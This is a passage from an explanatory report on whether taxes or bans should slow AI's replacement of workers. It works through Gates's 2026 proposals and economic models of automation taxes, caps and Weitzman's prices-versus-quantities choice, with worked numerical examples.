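# Taxes and Bans as Ways to Control How Fast AI Replaces Workers

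## The problem and the two kinds of policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do a growing share of the work that employers pay people for. Governments that want to slow the replacement of workers have two broad kinds of policy: taxes, which make it more expensive to use a machine in a worker's place, and bans, which make it illegal. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, proposed both in his essay *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, published on 26 August 2026. He would tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text or data that an AI model processes. He would also designate some work as "Human Reserved", so that people would keep doing it even where machines could.

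### What Gates proposed

The argument for the tax begins with the taxes employers already pay. A company that hires someone pays payroll tax on the wages, while a company that buys a robot can usually write off the price at once. "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines," Gates writes. He expects a new tax to slow the move away from human labour "a little" and to raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net. He wants lawmakers to design it to spare plainly beneficial uses, such as cheaper medicine and education.

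Gates has held a version of this view for almost a decade. Delaney (2017) reported his call for a robot tax to slow the spread of automation at least temporarily and pay for other kinds of employment. Many economists disliked it. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots* (Pringle, 2026) recounts that former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress", and that Robert Seamans of New York University warned it would lower growth and, where robots complement workers, hiring too. Gates now grants that the tax is inefficient in the economist's sense, but he answers that critics leave out the value of work to individuals and society, and that a country made richer by AI can accept some inefficiency to keep people employed.

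Gates has changed his position more on bans. In 2017 he called taxation "a better way to handle it than just banning some elements", according to Morris (2017). In 2026 he compares Human Reserved work to a nature reserve, where a society could build roads but chooses not to. He gives two reasons for reserving a job. The first is economic, since automation may displace many people who cannot easily change jobs. He doubts, for example, that a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction would find elder care fulfilling. The second is the human contact itself, and he thinks a robot should not tell a patient about an incurable disease even though it could.

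In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates described two ways to reserve jobs for people. He would reserve some permanently, and mentioned childcare and jury service as work that suits humans better. He would protect others temporarily for workers who cannot realistically start a new career, such as factory workers nearing retirement. He would not shut AI out of education or health care completely, since protected teachers and nurses could still use it.

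Gates told Axios that, by his own rough estimate, 40% of jobs could initially be reserved for people "in a very extreme form", and that he could get no higher. Even that would leave most jobs exposed to automation. GeekWire reports that he used Claude, an AI chatbot, to work through ways of reaching 40%, including shorter workdays and earlier retirement to spread the remaining work around. Gates leaves open who would choose the reserved jobs, how to stop companies from cheating, and what to do about foreign competitors that automate the same work. Replying in GeekWire, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni agreed with Gates about the problem but rejected most of his proposed solutions.

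### Terms

*Displacement* is the loss of a job, or of paid tasks, because a machine or an AI system does the work instead. A supermarket that installs self-service tills and lets two cashiers go has displaced two workers. *Pace* is how fast displacement happens, not how much of it happens in the end. A supermarket chain might install these tills in all its shops in one year or over fifteen. Policies that act on pace go by several names.

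| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | Any charge that rises with the use of machines or AI in place of workers, whatever the government levies it on | A yearly fee on each self-service till |
| Token tax | An automation tax on the units of text or data that an AI model processes, which the seller collects when it sells the model's use | A small charge on every reply from a shop's AI help desk |
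| Ban | A legal rule that forbids using AI or machines for certain work, or forbids replacing workers with them | A rule that no nursery may leave children in a robot's care |
| Reserved occupation | A job that only a human being may lawfully hold | Juror |
| Cap | A limit on how much automation the law allows; a ban sets the limit at zero | A rule that at most half of a shop's tills may be self-service |
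| Moratorium | A ban that lasts for a set time or until lawmakers review it | A two-year halt on driverless taxis in a city |
| Human-presence requirement | A rule that a person must be on hand while a machine works | An operator in the seat of a driverless car |

### A difference of degree

In practice, there is no sharp line between a tax and a ban, even though a tax permits what a ban forbids. An example that Gates mentions in passing, a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot, illustrates this.

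Over a working year of 2,000 hours, the robot saves the employer $20,000. A tax of $2 for each hour the robot works cuts the saving to $16,000, and the employer still buys the robot. A tax of $12 an hour raises the robot's cost to $22 an hour, and an employer who looks only at cost keeps the worker, just as under a ban. Suppose instead that the law forbids the robot, the fine is $20,000 a year for each job, and inspectors catch one offender in five. The expected fine is $4,000 a year, or $2 an hour, so this ban has the same effect as the $2 tax on an employer who cares only about money.

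A high tax doesn't work exactly like a ban. Some employers would pay even $12 an hour, for instance if they couldn't find anyone for the night shift. And a ban backed by prison or the loss of a business licence has no obvious dollar equivalent. But a policy's effect on pace depends more on how the expected penalty compares with the saving than on whether the law is written as a tax or a ban. That comparison also changes over time. If the robot's cost falls to $5 an hour, the $12 tax raises it to only $17, and the tax no longer works as a ban.

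Press accounts of Gates's essay differ on this point. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) describes "new taxes and bans", while The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes 'Human Reserved' jobs and a tax on AI tokens* describes a tax rather than a ban. Either reading is possible because Gates does not say what would happen to a firm that used a machine for a reserved job.

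### Why pace matters

Automating a given number of jobs over three years affects workers very differently from automating them over twenty. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) explains that when demand for a skill drops sharply, many people who have it lose their jobs and must look for new ones. The paper adds that employers lay off fewer people when demand falls gradually, because some workers with the skill retire and new workers enter other fields.

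In a hypothetical occupation with 100,000 workers, 4% retire or leave each year, and AI eventually halves the number that employers need. If employers stop hiring, the occupation shrinks by half in about 17 years without layoffs. But if the need halves in three years, ordinary departures account for only about 11,500 of the 50,000 lost jobs, and employers lay off the other 38,500 people.

Layoffs of this kind do lasting damage. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, studied people who had lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that they took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Those aged 35 and over returned to full-time work about five weeks later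 than other displaced workers, and younger people about three weeks later. Goldman's research on earlier technologies, using data going back to 1979, found that displaced workers' earnings grew more slowly for years afterwards. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as the rest.

Extra time therefore helps most the workers who are least able to retrain or move. US government figures on workers displaced for any reason are consistent with this. Among those displaced between 2023 and 2025 from jobs they had held for at least three years, 72.9% of people aged 25 to 54 were working again by January 2026, compared with 57.3% of people aged 55 to 64. A slower pace would let many workers in the older age group keep their current jobs until they retire.

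The slow path harms people too. In the made-up occupation, nobody loses a job, but no young people are hired for 17 years. Slowing automation also delays any benefits it brings, and any decision about how much to slow it should account for that delay.

Displacement also arrives unevenly. Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to about 9% of workers, and finds that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover after each drop. A displacement rate that looks low when averaged over ten years may therefore include one or two years of very heavy job losses.

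### The evidence in late 2026

Headline figures for the United States show very little of this yet. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. However, Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the unemployment rate fell only because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Analysts disagreed about whether this was bad news. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want work already have it.

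Layoffs are rare. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, about 1% of payrolls, and that in early November the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record. But hiring is also weak, so the people who suffer are mostly those trying to find jobs.

Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 through October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, or some 0.3% of the layoffs in an ordinary month. The count includes only announced cuts for which the company named AI as the reason, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It could also be too high, since a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. In June, Goldman used its own model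 to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such cuts announced in May 2026, a record and about 40% of all cuts announced that month. In October it counted 1,265, the fewest of the year. A policy tied to these counts would have gone from strict to loose within five months.

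The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no widespread displacement across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed ones, and the gap had widened steadily over the past year. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. They think employers are adjusting mainly by hiring fewer young people. If so, the slow path of the made-up occupation is already under way.

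Others doubt that AI is the cause. Economists at Google pointed to interest rates, Fortune (2026) reported, and other critics pointed to overhiring by technology companies in earlier years. Anil Gupta of the University of Maryland disputes the pattern itself. In *Smith's Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates' AI Job‑Loss Warnings* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026), he notes that advertisements aimed at recent graduates made up 12.6% of US job postings at the end of 2025, up from 11.7% when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Both findings can be true, because Gupta counts advertisements in every occupation, while the payroll study compares employment across occupations. The 19% is a gap between two groups, and some of the young people missing from exposed occupations, such as software and customer service, may be working elsewhere.

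Observers agree more about the present than about what comes next. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", and Narayanan expects checking and supervision to grow as the core tasks shrink, leaving people with plenty to do. Goldman expects one more year of low hiring and low firing before displacement begins to have a larger effect. Gates expects much worse than either. The figures for 2026 cannot settle this disagreement, because they only cover what employers did with the AI they had by then. They do suggest that large layoffs have not happened as of late 2026, so a government that wants to act before them still can.

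### Who gains from automation now

The *adopting firm*, a business that uses AI to do work its employees used to do, is the first to gain. In the robot example, it gains $20,000 a year for each job. A quarter of US business establishments used AI by late 2026, according to the Census Bureau survey that Goldman cites. The share was above 60% in computing and publishing. Growth in AI use had slowed among firms with fewer than ten employees.

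A firm that automates may not keep its gain for long. Once competitors automate too, they can cut prices, which passes part of the saving to customers. Where competition is weak, the firm's shareholders keep more of the saving. Gates expects market forces to speed up adoption. He also expects more of the benefit to go to a fairly small group if governments do nothing.

*AI suppliers*, the businesses that sell models, computing power, chips or robots, earn money whether or not AI pays off for the firms that adopt it. Goldman estimates that companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, said in April that even where AI is not replacing jobs, the money for those jobs is going to AI. Suppliers can see that an automation tax would hurt them. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia,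 publicly disagreed with Gates's proposal within days.

Some workers also gain. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Nobody knows how the gains will be divided in the long run. Dynan and colleagues set out four scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the mildest, the extra income goes to everyone in proportion to what they would have earned without AI. In the harshest, the number of workers falls by 6% and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. A tax or a ban would take something from different people in each scenario.

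### Three tests

A policymaker choosing between a tax and a ban, or combining them, needs to ask whether each can be passed, whether it can be undone, and how it affects the firms that gain from automation. A tax could be hard to pass. Gates told Axios that he was asking for the biggest change to the tax system in his lifetime, at a time when politics was more polarised than at any other point in his life. Protection meant for factory workers near retirement should end when they retire, but it may be hard to remove if other people have come to depend on it by then. A tax may leave firms automating at a lower profit, while a ban may stop them from automating the work at all or shelter firms that never automated. How firms respond will affect whether the policy passes and how long it lasts.

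## Deciding whether to slow automation, and by how much

An employer deciding whether to automate a job compares the cost of the worker with the cost of the machine, but other people bear some of the consequences. The worker loses income, businesses where the worker shopped lose sales, and the government may lose tax revenue. An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. A *Pigouvian tax*, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is set equal to the harm an action does to others, so that the person acting takes that harm into account.

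Economists have proposed several reasons for taxing automation, and the tax rates they calculate range from 1% of a robot's price to 30% of a worker's wage. Each of these arguments has to overcome a well-known result that implies automation should not be taxed.

### Why the usual answer is no tax

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax the inputs firms use to produce goods and services. Robots are inputs, and so are AI models that answer customer emails. Under this production efficiency theorem, a government does best to let firms produce as much as they can from the resources available, then share out the proceeds through taxes on people's income and spending.

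Gates's example of a $20-an-hour worker and a $10-an-hour robot shows why. Suppose the worker could find another job at $13 an hour. A tax high enough to block the robot leaves the worker with $20 and the employer with no saving. If the employer buys the robot instead, the government can take $8 of the $10 saving and give it to the worker, who then has $21, while the employer keeps $2. Both are better off because the economy now has the robot's work as well as what the worker produces in the new job. A worker who couldn't find another job would lose $20 an hour, more than the $10 saving could replace.

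The theorem also assumes that the government knows whom to pay and how much. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) explain in *Should Robots be Taxed?* that it requires a separate tax rate for each type of worker, even when two types earn the same income. Tax authorities mostly see how much people earn, not whether a machine threatens their job. Most arguments for an automation tax start from a gap like this between the theorem's conditions and what governments can do.

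### Lost customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues for a large automation tax on the grounds that workers are also customers. A firm that lays people off keeps all the savings, but those people then spend less, and most of the lost sales would have gone to other firms. Each firm therefore automates more than the firms would choose if they decided together.

In the model, identical firms sell the same product, and four quantities determine how much they automate:

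- s is the saving on each automated task, which equals the wage w minus the AI's cost c.
- ℓ is the spending that all the firms together lose for each displaced worker. It equals λ(1 − η)w, where η is the share of lost income that new jobs or benefits replace, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the firms' product.
- N is the number of firms.
- k measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate.

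Suppose each task takes an hour and the wage is $20. With the paper's illustrative values, AI does the task for 30% of the wage, or $6, and saves $14. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost $20 (η = 0.30) and is $14 short. Half of that shortfall (λ = 0.5), or $7, would have gone to the seven firms in the example, so each firm loses $1. Adapting AI costs almost nothing for the easiest task and rises evenly to $20 for the hardest (k equals the wage).

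A firm deciding alone compares the cost of adapting AI to the next task with its own gain, which is the $14 saving minus its $1 of lost sales. It automates every task that costs less than $13 to adapt:

competitive rate = (s − ℓ/N)/k = (14 − 1)/20 = 65%

If the firms decided together, they would count all $7 of lost sales:

jointly best rate = (s − ℓ)/k = (14 − 7)/20 = 35%

The firm already bears $1 of the $7. A tax equal to the other $6 makes it act as if it bore the whole loss:

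correcting tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 7 × 6/7 = $6, or 0.30 of the wage

With the tax, a firm gains only $7 from automating a task and stops at 35% of its tasks. Workers' total income, including whatever displaced workers recover, then falls by 24.5%, compared with 45.5% at the competitive automation rate of 65%. The firms also earn more at 35% than at 65%.

Firms in this model automate too much even when they foresee the consequences. A firm loses sales when its rivals lay people off, whether or not it automates too, so holding back only forfeits its own saving. A mutual promise to hold back fails for the same reason. More competition worsens the problem. A monopolist would bear the full $7 and stop at 35% without any tax, while a firm with very many rivals would automate almost 70% of its tasks.

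Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that two popular alternatives, a universal basic income and a tax on profits, would leave the 65% unchanged. A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, adds the same amount to a firm's sales however many tasks the firm automates. If the government takes a quarter of all profits, the decision that earns the most before tax still earns the most after it. Both policies could still help people who lose their jobs. Payments that go only to displaced workers would change the 65%, because they raise η and so reduce the spending that firms lose.

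Whether there should be a tax, and how large it should be, depends heavily on η. The other values in this table are the same as in the example.

| Share of lost income replaced (η) | Spending lost per task (ℓ) | Competitive rate | Jointly best rate | Correcting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $7 | 65% | 35% | Tax of $6 |
| 0.60 | $4 | 67% | 50% | Tax of $3.43 |
| 1.00 | $0 | 70% | 70% | None |
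| 1.20 | A gain of $2 | 71% | 80% | Subsidy of $1.71 |

In the last row, displaced workers move to jobs that pay 20% more than their old ones. Each firm automates too little because other firms get most of the benefit from these workers' extra spending. The reasoning that supports a tax then supports a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that earlier technologies often led to better-paid work eventually, and that building data centres could do so now. But they think η is below 1 in most economies, because studies of displaced workers find large and lasting losses of earnings.

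Those studies may not settle the matter, because they follow individuals, while a firm's sales depend on what everyone earns. If a supermarket lays off a cashier and a data centre hires an electrician who had been out of work, the cashier loses income, but total spending may not fall. On the other hand, η is probably lowest just after a wave of layoffs and rises as people find work. The model covers a single period, so it gives a level of automation rather than a pace. According to the paper, the right tax should shrink as workers find new jobs, so this is an argument for a temporary tax.

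A more serious weakness is that the model includes firms' losses from lower prices but leaves out the gains to anyone still buying. In its basic version, a firm produces the same amount whether people or machines do the work, so when spending falls, only the price changes. This leads to strange results. Each automated task costs workers $14 and earns the firms at most $7 combined, so a government that valued a dollar of wages even half as much as a dollar of profit would allow no automation at all. In another version, AI produces more than the worker it replaces. Firms then automate even more, to take customers from one another, and the correcting tax rises. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates what people gain from cheaper goods.

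The basic model also simplifies by assuming that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' product. If they spent half, the competitive rate in the example would fall only from 65% to about 61%.

The argument can be tested by looking at profits during mass layoffs. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so a fall would be hard to explain without something like this trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement is not yet large enough for the effect to be visible, and they describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. The $6 tax is therefore best read as an illustration of how the trap works, not as an estimate for any real industry.

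### Workers who cannot borrow

A different argument concerns pace directly and would hold even without competition between firms. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, point out that displaced workers often earn much less for a few years and then partly recover. An office clerk who earned $50,000 might get by on $25,000 while retraining and expect $45,000 afterwards. It would make sense for the clerk to borrow against the later salary, but few banks lend to someone without a job. Extra money during retraining is therefore worth far more to the clerk than the same sum later.

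Firms do not take this into account, because they weigh costs and profits in different years using the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect how badly the clerk needs money now. If automation comes a little later, wages in the affected occupation hold up for longer, when workers most need the income. Beraja and Zorzi show that firms therefore automate too fast, even from the standpoint of a government that does not care about inequality. Once workers have finished moving to other occupations, the reason for the tax is gone.

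To quantify this, they fitted a model to the US economy since 1980, when 56% of workers had routine jobs. In the model, half of the eventual automation takes place within 16 years without a tax, and within 22 years with the best tax they could find. That tax, on investment in automation, starts at about 5%, rises over a decade to between 6.5% and 7%, and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

Slowing automation in this way benefits workers in the automated occupations as much as letting them spend 0.80% more throughout their lives, but other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, partly because firms pay lower dividends. The overall gain is 0.20%. An earlier draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), put it at 4%, twenty times as much, so the size of the benefit depends on modelling choices. The published figure is fairly stable within the final model, where most of the alternative assumptions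 give between 0.19% and 0.24%, including one in which automation equipment wears out twice as fast, as AI software might.

The government could instead give displaced workers money. In the model, large enough payments would solve the problem, but they would be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the benefit of the tax would take about $19,000 for the average worker in an automated occupation, or $1.1 trillion in all. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Beraja and Zorzi put the value of that programme over all future years at $27.6 billion.

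How well these figures apply to AI depends on how quickly it displaces workers. The model reproduces a change that took decades, in which half of the growth in the wage gap between routine and other occupations took 15 years. Beraja and Zorzi report that slowing automation brings larger gains when the gap opens faster. If AI displaces workers over five years rather than thirty, the case for slowing it is stronger than the 0.20% figure indicates, though nobody has calculated by how much.

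### Inequality

Governments already reduce inequality through income tax and benefits, so a tax on robots needs a further justification. Guerreiro and colleagues base one on the limits of income tax. Suppose a government pays generous benefits to people on a clerk's income. An engineer with a much higher hourly wage could earn that income in a few hours a week and collect the same benefits. The wider the gap in hourly pay, the more tempting this becomes, and the less generous the benefits can be.

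Robots widen the pay gap between routine workers, such as clerks, and non-routine workers, such as engineers, because they replace the first group and make the second more productive. A robot tax narrows this gap before income tax is applied, which lets the government do more for routine workers. But the tax also makes production less efficient, so the best tax balances the benefit to routine workers against the lost efficiency.

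In Guerreiro and colleagues' model of the US economy, the best tax on robots is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. The rate declines because the model assumes that people choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it later. The tax protects people who, much like the 55-year-old construction worker in Gates's essay, chose routine work before they knew automation was coming. Young people can still choose differently, and a permanent tax would weaken their reason to do so. However, Guerreiro and colleagues warn that a government that had promised to end the tax would later be tempted to keep it, since each new generation of routine workers would also be unable to change occupations by then.

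They reject one of Gates's reasons for taxing robots, which is to replace the taxes that displaced workers no longer pay. In their model, automation raises total output and therefore total tax revenue, so there is no shortfall to fill.

Costinot and Werning (2022) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*. Their formula needs few assumptions about how robots and workers combine in production. It mainly requires a measurement of how robots change wages at different points in the income distribution, for which they used research on US industrial robots by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The 2022 draft gives a tax of between 3.78% and 6.42%. Dizikes (2022), reporting on the published version for MIT News in *Should we tax robots?*, gives a range of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning told MIT News that supporters of a steep tax are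 "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

In a numerical example, Costinot and Werning found that the best tax on automation stayed small however much weight the government gave to the poor, as long as income tax was also set at its best level. The best automation tax can even fall as automation spreads, because each additional robot may widen the wage gap less than the ones before it. A government that raised the tax as the number of robots grew could therefore be moving it further from the best level.

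Both sets of figures concern machines that replace lower-paid workers, which AI may not do. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, divide workers into cognitive and manual. They assume that AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to that of manual workers, while older kinds of machinery do the opposite. As long as cognitive workers are paid more, AI narrows the pay gap, and the best policy is then to subsidise AI and tax other machinery.

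This reverses once AI becomes good enough at cognitive work that accountants or programmers start to consider manual jobs. Further progress in AI then hurts the group that is falling behind, and the government should tax AI and subsidise other machinery. Growiec and colleagues think AI could reach this threshold soon. Their conclusion stays the same with a basic income, but they don't give a rate for either stage.

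It is risky to apply a tax rate calculated for factory robots to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment fell among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, including software developers. Developers are usually well paid, so an argument based purely on inequality might not favour protecting them. Customer service workers are also exposed but earn far less, and a single tax on AI would treat both groups alike.

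### A tax system that favours machines

A detailed study supports Gates's complaint that the tax system nudges employers towards machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that US taxes take between 25.5% and 33.5% of the return to labour. They put the share for software and equipment at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. Rules that let firms deduct the cost of machines faster explain about half of that decline.

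Taxing labor more heavily than machines can make automation profitable when it saves almost nothing. If a job costs an employer $100, including $30 in tax, and a machine does the same work for $98, including $5 in tax, the employer saves $2 by switching. But if the worker finds no other job, the government loses $25. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation". The machine displaces a worker and adds very little to productivity, so preventing the switch costs the economy little.

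"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" estimates that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, almost the reverse of the present pattern. Labour should have the lower rate because other problems in the labour market already hold employment down. Adopting these rates would raise employment by 4.02% and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. It would also remove the need for an automation tax, in line with the production efficiency theorem, because employers would then compare workers and machines at prices that reflect their true cost to society.

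The automation tax is a second-best option for a government that can't change its other taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues put the rate at 10.15%, which means that an employer would automate a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than 10.15%. The tax would raise employment by 1.14%. It applies only to machines that take over work people could do, not to better machines for work that is already automated. A government can also combine it with lower taxes on capital in general. In one such combination, a 12.9% automation tax and a slightly lower capital tax would raise employment by 1.59%.

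Critics dispute both the research and the case for taxing machinery more. The think tank ITIF (2020) argued that a policy report based on the same research was wrong about how automation affects employment and how heavily the US taxes labour and machinery. ITIF also expected higher taxes on machinery to hold back wages. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the researchers' example of self-service tills leaves out the useful things cashiers can do once they no longer have to work at a checkout.

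The second objection concerns the most important assumption. If displaced cashiers soon find other work, they keep paying tax, and the government loses much less than $25 in the example above. Acemoglu and colleagues assume instead that employment is already too low and that automation lowers it further. The US unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, so a low rate doesn't rule this out.

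Of the arguments for an automation tax, the easiest for a sceptic to accept is that the tax code favours machines over workers. Even someone who wants the government to stay neutral between the two can object to that. The natural remedy, though, is to tax labour less or reduce tax breaks for investment, and a special tax on AI is only a substitute. The estimates also stop soon after the 2017 reform, so a government would need new ones before choosing a rate.

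### AI at work and AI at home

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between taxing the AI tokens that businesses use in production and taxing those that consumers use. A law firm that uses AI to review contracts is using it to produce something else, so the production efficiency theorem is an argument against taxing its tokens. A family that uses AI to plan a holiday is a final consumer, and a tax on its tokens works like any other sales tax.

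Korinek and Lockwood examine how governments can raise money if AI takes over most work and wages no longer provide much to tax. For the first stage, they recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes. Token taxes and taxes on robot services fit this approach as long as businesses don't pay them. Taxing robots or computing power at this stage would discourage investment. These taxes would become appropriate only later, if AI systems came to use a growing share of the economy's resources for purposes other than human consumption. In a simple version of that case, the best tax on AI capital is about 4%.

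This advice conflicts with the aim of slowing displacement. A token tax that exempts businesses doesn't discourage them from replacing workers, while one that includes them has the effect Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid. Gates hopes that one tax will both slow automation and pay for retraining. A tax on households alone can raise money but won't keep anyone in a job, and a tax that covers businesses will raise less money the more it discourages them from automating.

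Korinek and Lockwood explicitly leave aside taxes meant to change behaviour, and they accept that taxing harm to others can make an economy more efficient, so their paper does not show that slowing automation is a mistake. Anyone who wants to tax AI in production therefore has to identify a particular harm. Lost tax revenue is not enough, because a government can replace it in ways that do less damage.

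### How large a tax the arguments support

The proposed rates are hard to compare because they apply to different things, but Gates's example puts them on the same scale. This table shows how much each tax would add to the hourly cost of a $10-an-hour robot that replaces a worker paid $20 an hour, assuming that a tax on the robot's price raises its hourly cost in proportion.

| Reason for the tax | Highest rate | Robot's hourly cost with the tax | The reason disappears if |
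|---|---|---|---|
| Lost customers (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas) | 30% of the wage | $16.00 | Displaced workers recover all their lost income |
| Workers who cannot borrow (Beraja and Zorzi) | 7% | $10.70 | Workers can borrow, or the government supports them fully |
| Inequality, with fixed occupations (Guerreiro and colleagues) | 7% | $10.70 | The workers who could not switch have retired |
| Inequality, from measured wages (Costinot and Werning) | 6.42% | $10.64 | The government can tax each type of worker separately |
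| Taxes that favour machines (Acemoglu and colleagues) | 10.15% | $11.02 | Taxes on labour and capital are at their best levels |

Adding these rates together would be a mistake because the arguments overlap, and a policy that deals with one problem often reduces another. Generous support for displaced workers, for example, would both help those who cannot borrow and keep up consumer spending.

None of the taxes would save this worker's job, because even the largest leaves the robot $4 an hour cheaper than the worker. They would prevent automation that saves the employer very little, and delay some of the rest. Four of the five add about a dollar or less to the robot's cost, and the fifth comes from a model whose numbers are only illustrative.

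A government that wants to keep people in jobs that machines can do at half the cost therefore needs a reason that these models leave out. Gates offers two, the value of human contact and the value of work to workers and society. Economists can account for the second. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research by Korinek and a co-author, which found that rewarding people for working makes sense if work brings benefits they overlook when deciding whether to take a job, such as daily structure, social ties or political stability. Nobody has yet turned those benefits into a tax rate, but if they are large, they could justify a much higher tax on automating some jobs, or a ban.

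## Choosing between a price and a prohibition

A tax sets the price of automating a task and lets firms decide how many tasks to automate, while a cap or ban sets the amount, whatever that costs the firms. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman observed that economists tend to prefer prices while most other people prefer direct limits, and he found no general reason for either preference. He also noted that companies almost never run their own divisions by setting internal prices. The better choice depends on how much the government knows about costs and on how quickly the harm grows.

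### The same result by two routes

The lost-customers model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas is a convenient way to compare a tax with a ban. In the earlier example, AI does a $20 task for $6, and each displaced worker costs the firms $7 in sales, $1 of which falls on the firm that automates.

A tax of $6 per automated task cuts automation from 65% of tasks to the jointly best 35%, and a rule that no firm may automate more than 35% of its tasks does the same. If the government knows all the costs, it can reach this result with either policy, and it needs the same facts to set the right tax as to set the right cap.

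### When AI turns out cheaper than expected

Suppose the government chooses its policy while AI costs $6 a task, or 30% of the $20 wage, and the cost then falls to $2, or 10%. Automating a task now saves $18 before adaptation costs, but adapting AI to the hardest task still costs $20.

jointly best rate = (18 − 7)/20 = 55%

rate with the $6 tax = (18 − 6 − 1)/20 = 55%

rate with no policy = (18 − 1)/20 = 85%

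The tax is still exactly right, because it charges a firm for the sales other firms lose when it automates, and those losses don't depend on what AI costs. The cap holds firms at 35%, now 20 percentage points below the best rate. This reduces the firms' combined profit by $0.40 per task, counting both automated and unautomated tasks. If AI's cost had risen to $10 instead, the best rate would have been 15%. Firms would have chosen that rate under the tax, but the cap would have been 20 points too high.

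These figures are a new calculation from the published formulas. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't compare a tax with a cap.

### Which curve is steeper

The tax wins here because every displaced worker does the same $7 of harm. Weitzman's formula covers cases where the harm changes as automation spreads:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

He wrote it for something people want more of, such as clean air. Here that is restraint, meaning tasks that firms leave to people.

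- Δ (delta) is the average advantage of a tax over a cap, in dollars. If it is negative, the cap does better.
- σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of the marginal cost of restraint, which is the saving a firm gives up by leaving one more task to a person. It measures how far the government's estimate of that cost tends to be from the truth.
- C″ is the slope of that marginal cost, or how much it rises as firms leave more tasks to people.
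- B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit of restraint, which is the harm avoided by leaving one more task to a person. It is zero if every displaced worker does the same harm, and negative if the harm per worker grows as automation spreads.

Suppose AI's cost is equally likely to turn out at $2 or $10. The government's estimate of $6 is then off by $4 either way, and σ² is 16. C″ is $20, the range over which the cost of adapting AI rises. With constant harm, B″ is zero:

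Δ = 16 × (0 + 20) / (2 × 400) = $0.40

Now suppose that, around the 35% mark, the harm per displaced worker rises by 40 cents with each percentage point of automation. The cost of adapting AI rises by only 20 cents a point. B″ is then −40:

Δ = 16 × (−40 + 20) / (2 × 400) = −$0.40

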